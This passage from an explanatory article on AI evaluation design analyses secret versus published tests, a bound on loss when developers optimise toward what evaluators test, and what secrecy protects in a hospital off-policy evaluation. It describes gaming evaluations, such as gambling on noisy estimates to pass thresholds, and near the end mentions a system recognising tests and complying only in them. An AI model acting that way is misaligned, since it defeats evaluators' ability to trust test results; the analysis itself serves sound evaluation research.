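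An evaluator could instead keep its tests secret and score the system on one task drawn at random. A developer who considers mild and severe cases equally likely expects 0.7 from the generalist and 0.5 from the specialist, so it builds the generalist. This works even if the evaluator has no test for severe cases, as long as the developer thinks it might have one. The developer prefers the specialist only if it thinks the probability of a mild case is above 75 per cent.

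How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. Write μ here for the weight that each task has for society, and π̃ for the developer's belief about which task will be drawn. The paper's limit on the loss is

loss to society ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π̃)

B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make on any task, and TV is the total variation distance. If the developer's beliefs match society's weights exactly, the loss is zero. In the example, B is 0.6. When the developer is about to switch to the specialist, the distance is 0.25, so the limit is 0.6, while society's loss from switching is 0.2.

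The factor of 4 is larger than necessary. On any task, the difference between two models lies between −B and B, so replacing one set of weights with another changes the average difference by at most 2B · TV. This halves the limit, to 0.3 in the example.

### What repeated tests reveal

A score based on one task is very noisy, so evaluators normally use several. If they also publish those tasks, the developer gradually learns what the evaluator tests. Let k be the number of tasks revealed in each round, N the number of tasks in the universe, and m = kt the number revealed after t rounds, counting repeats. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with beliefs that match society's weights and updates them as tasks appear. The limit then becomes

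loss to society ≤ 4B · m / (m + N)

The fraction is the weight that the developer's updated belief gives to the observed tasks. The choice of model can never change the average score by more than B, so the limit adds no information once 4m / (m + N) reaches 1, which happens when m is a third of N. With 1,000 tasks and 10 revealed per round, the limit is 0.99B after 33 rounds and 1.01B after 34.

Using the factor of 2 instead extends the useful period to just under 100 rounds. The table compares both versions for a universe of 1,000 tasks, assuming that a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3.

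| Tasks revealed per round | Standard deviation of the score | Limit says nothing after (factor 4) | Limit says nothing after (factor 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 334 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
| 10 | 0.09 | 34 rounds | 100 rounds |
| 100 | 0.03 | 4 rounds | 10 rounds |

After these points the developer may still be building good models, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The formula treats the developer's initial belief as worth N observations, here 1,000. The theorem's statement describes a much weaker initial belief, but its proof uses this one. If the initial belief were worth only 100 observations, the guarantee would end sooner, after only four rounds of 10 tasks for the limit with the factor of 4.

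Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak of information but makes each score noisier, so a weak policy is again more likely to pass a fixed threshold by chance.

The evaluator can also keep changing what it tests. If it replaces a share ρ of its test distribution in each round, old observations become less relevant, and the developer never has more than about k/ρ useful ones. With k = 10 tasks per round and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 100 observations, which would receive a weight of 9 per cent in the developer's belief. The new tasks have to fill real gaps, and evaluators learn about those partly from failures after deployment. Adding tasks can be slow. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a public leaderboard for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

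The theory was tested in a simulation based on the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. The questions were reduced to eight underlying skills, and the evaluator knew only the tasks that required four of them. A simulated developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks built a nearly optimal model under the random test, but a clearly worse one under a published test, however many tasks the evaluator published. In repeated rounds without correction, the loss grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With correction, the loss rose at first and then fell. No real developer took part, and the simulated one behaved as the theory assumes.

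### What secrecy can and cannot protect

In off-policy evaluation, the hospital could hide several things from the system and its developer.

| What the hospital hides | What this prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The logged outcomes | Favouring treatments whose recorded patients happened to do well | Learning about the log from repeated results |
| The approval threshold | Tuning the size of the weights to the threshold | Gambling with a noisy estimate |
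| The logging policy | Looking up which treatments clinicians never gave | Guessing them, or choosing them by accident |
| The fitted outcome model | Optimizing directly against its predictions | Exploiting errors that similar models share |
| The choice of test cases | Preparing for particular cases | Recognizing that a test is under way |

Secrecy works best for the logged outcomes. A system that has never seen them cannot favor the records that had good outcomes by chance, which is why a second log corrects the winner's curse. This protection weakens as the hospital reports results, because each reported estimate contains information about the log. The hospital can slow this by reporting only whether a policy passed.

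Hiding the threshold helps much less. The earlier gamble with a rare drug succeeded 39 per cent of the time when the developer knew the threshold. Suppose the developer knows only that the threshold is no higher than 0.8. In a log of 500 patients who each had a 1 in 400 chance of receiving a drug, each treated survivor adds 400 / 500 = 0.8 to the estimate, so one is enough to pass whatever the threshold is. If 30 per cent of treated patients survive, the policy passes 31 per cent of the time.

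Secrecy cannot correct the bias from missing treatments, which is present whether or not the system has information about them. It also cannot correct an outcome model's errors, and a developer can fit a similar model to similar data and optimize against that. Choosing one of several models at random for each evaluation would help against errors specific to one model, but not if all of them add up the benefits of the two toxic drugs.

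Secrecy also doesn't stop repeated selection from favouring policies that benefit from a persistent flaw, and it makes the flaw harder for outsiders to find. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability.

Choosing test cases at random does not stop a system from recognizing them as tests and complying in all of them, like the coding assistant in the evaluation game. The hospital could instead audit randomly chosen treatment decisions after deployment to examine the behaviour that patients experience, but it would already be treating patients under the policy by then.
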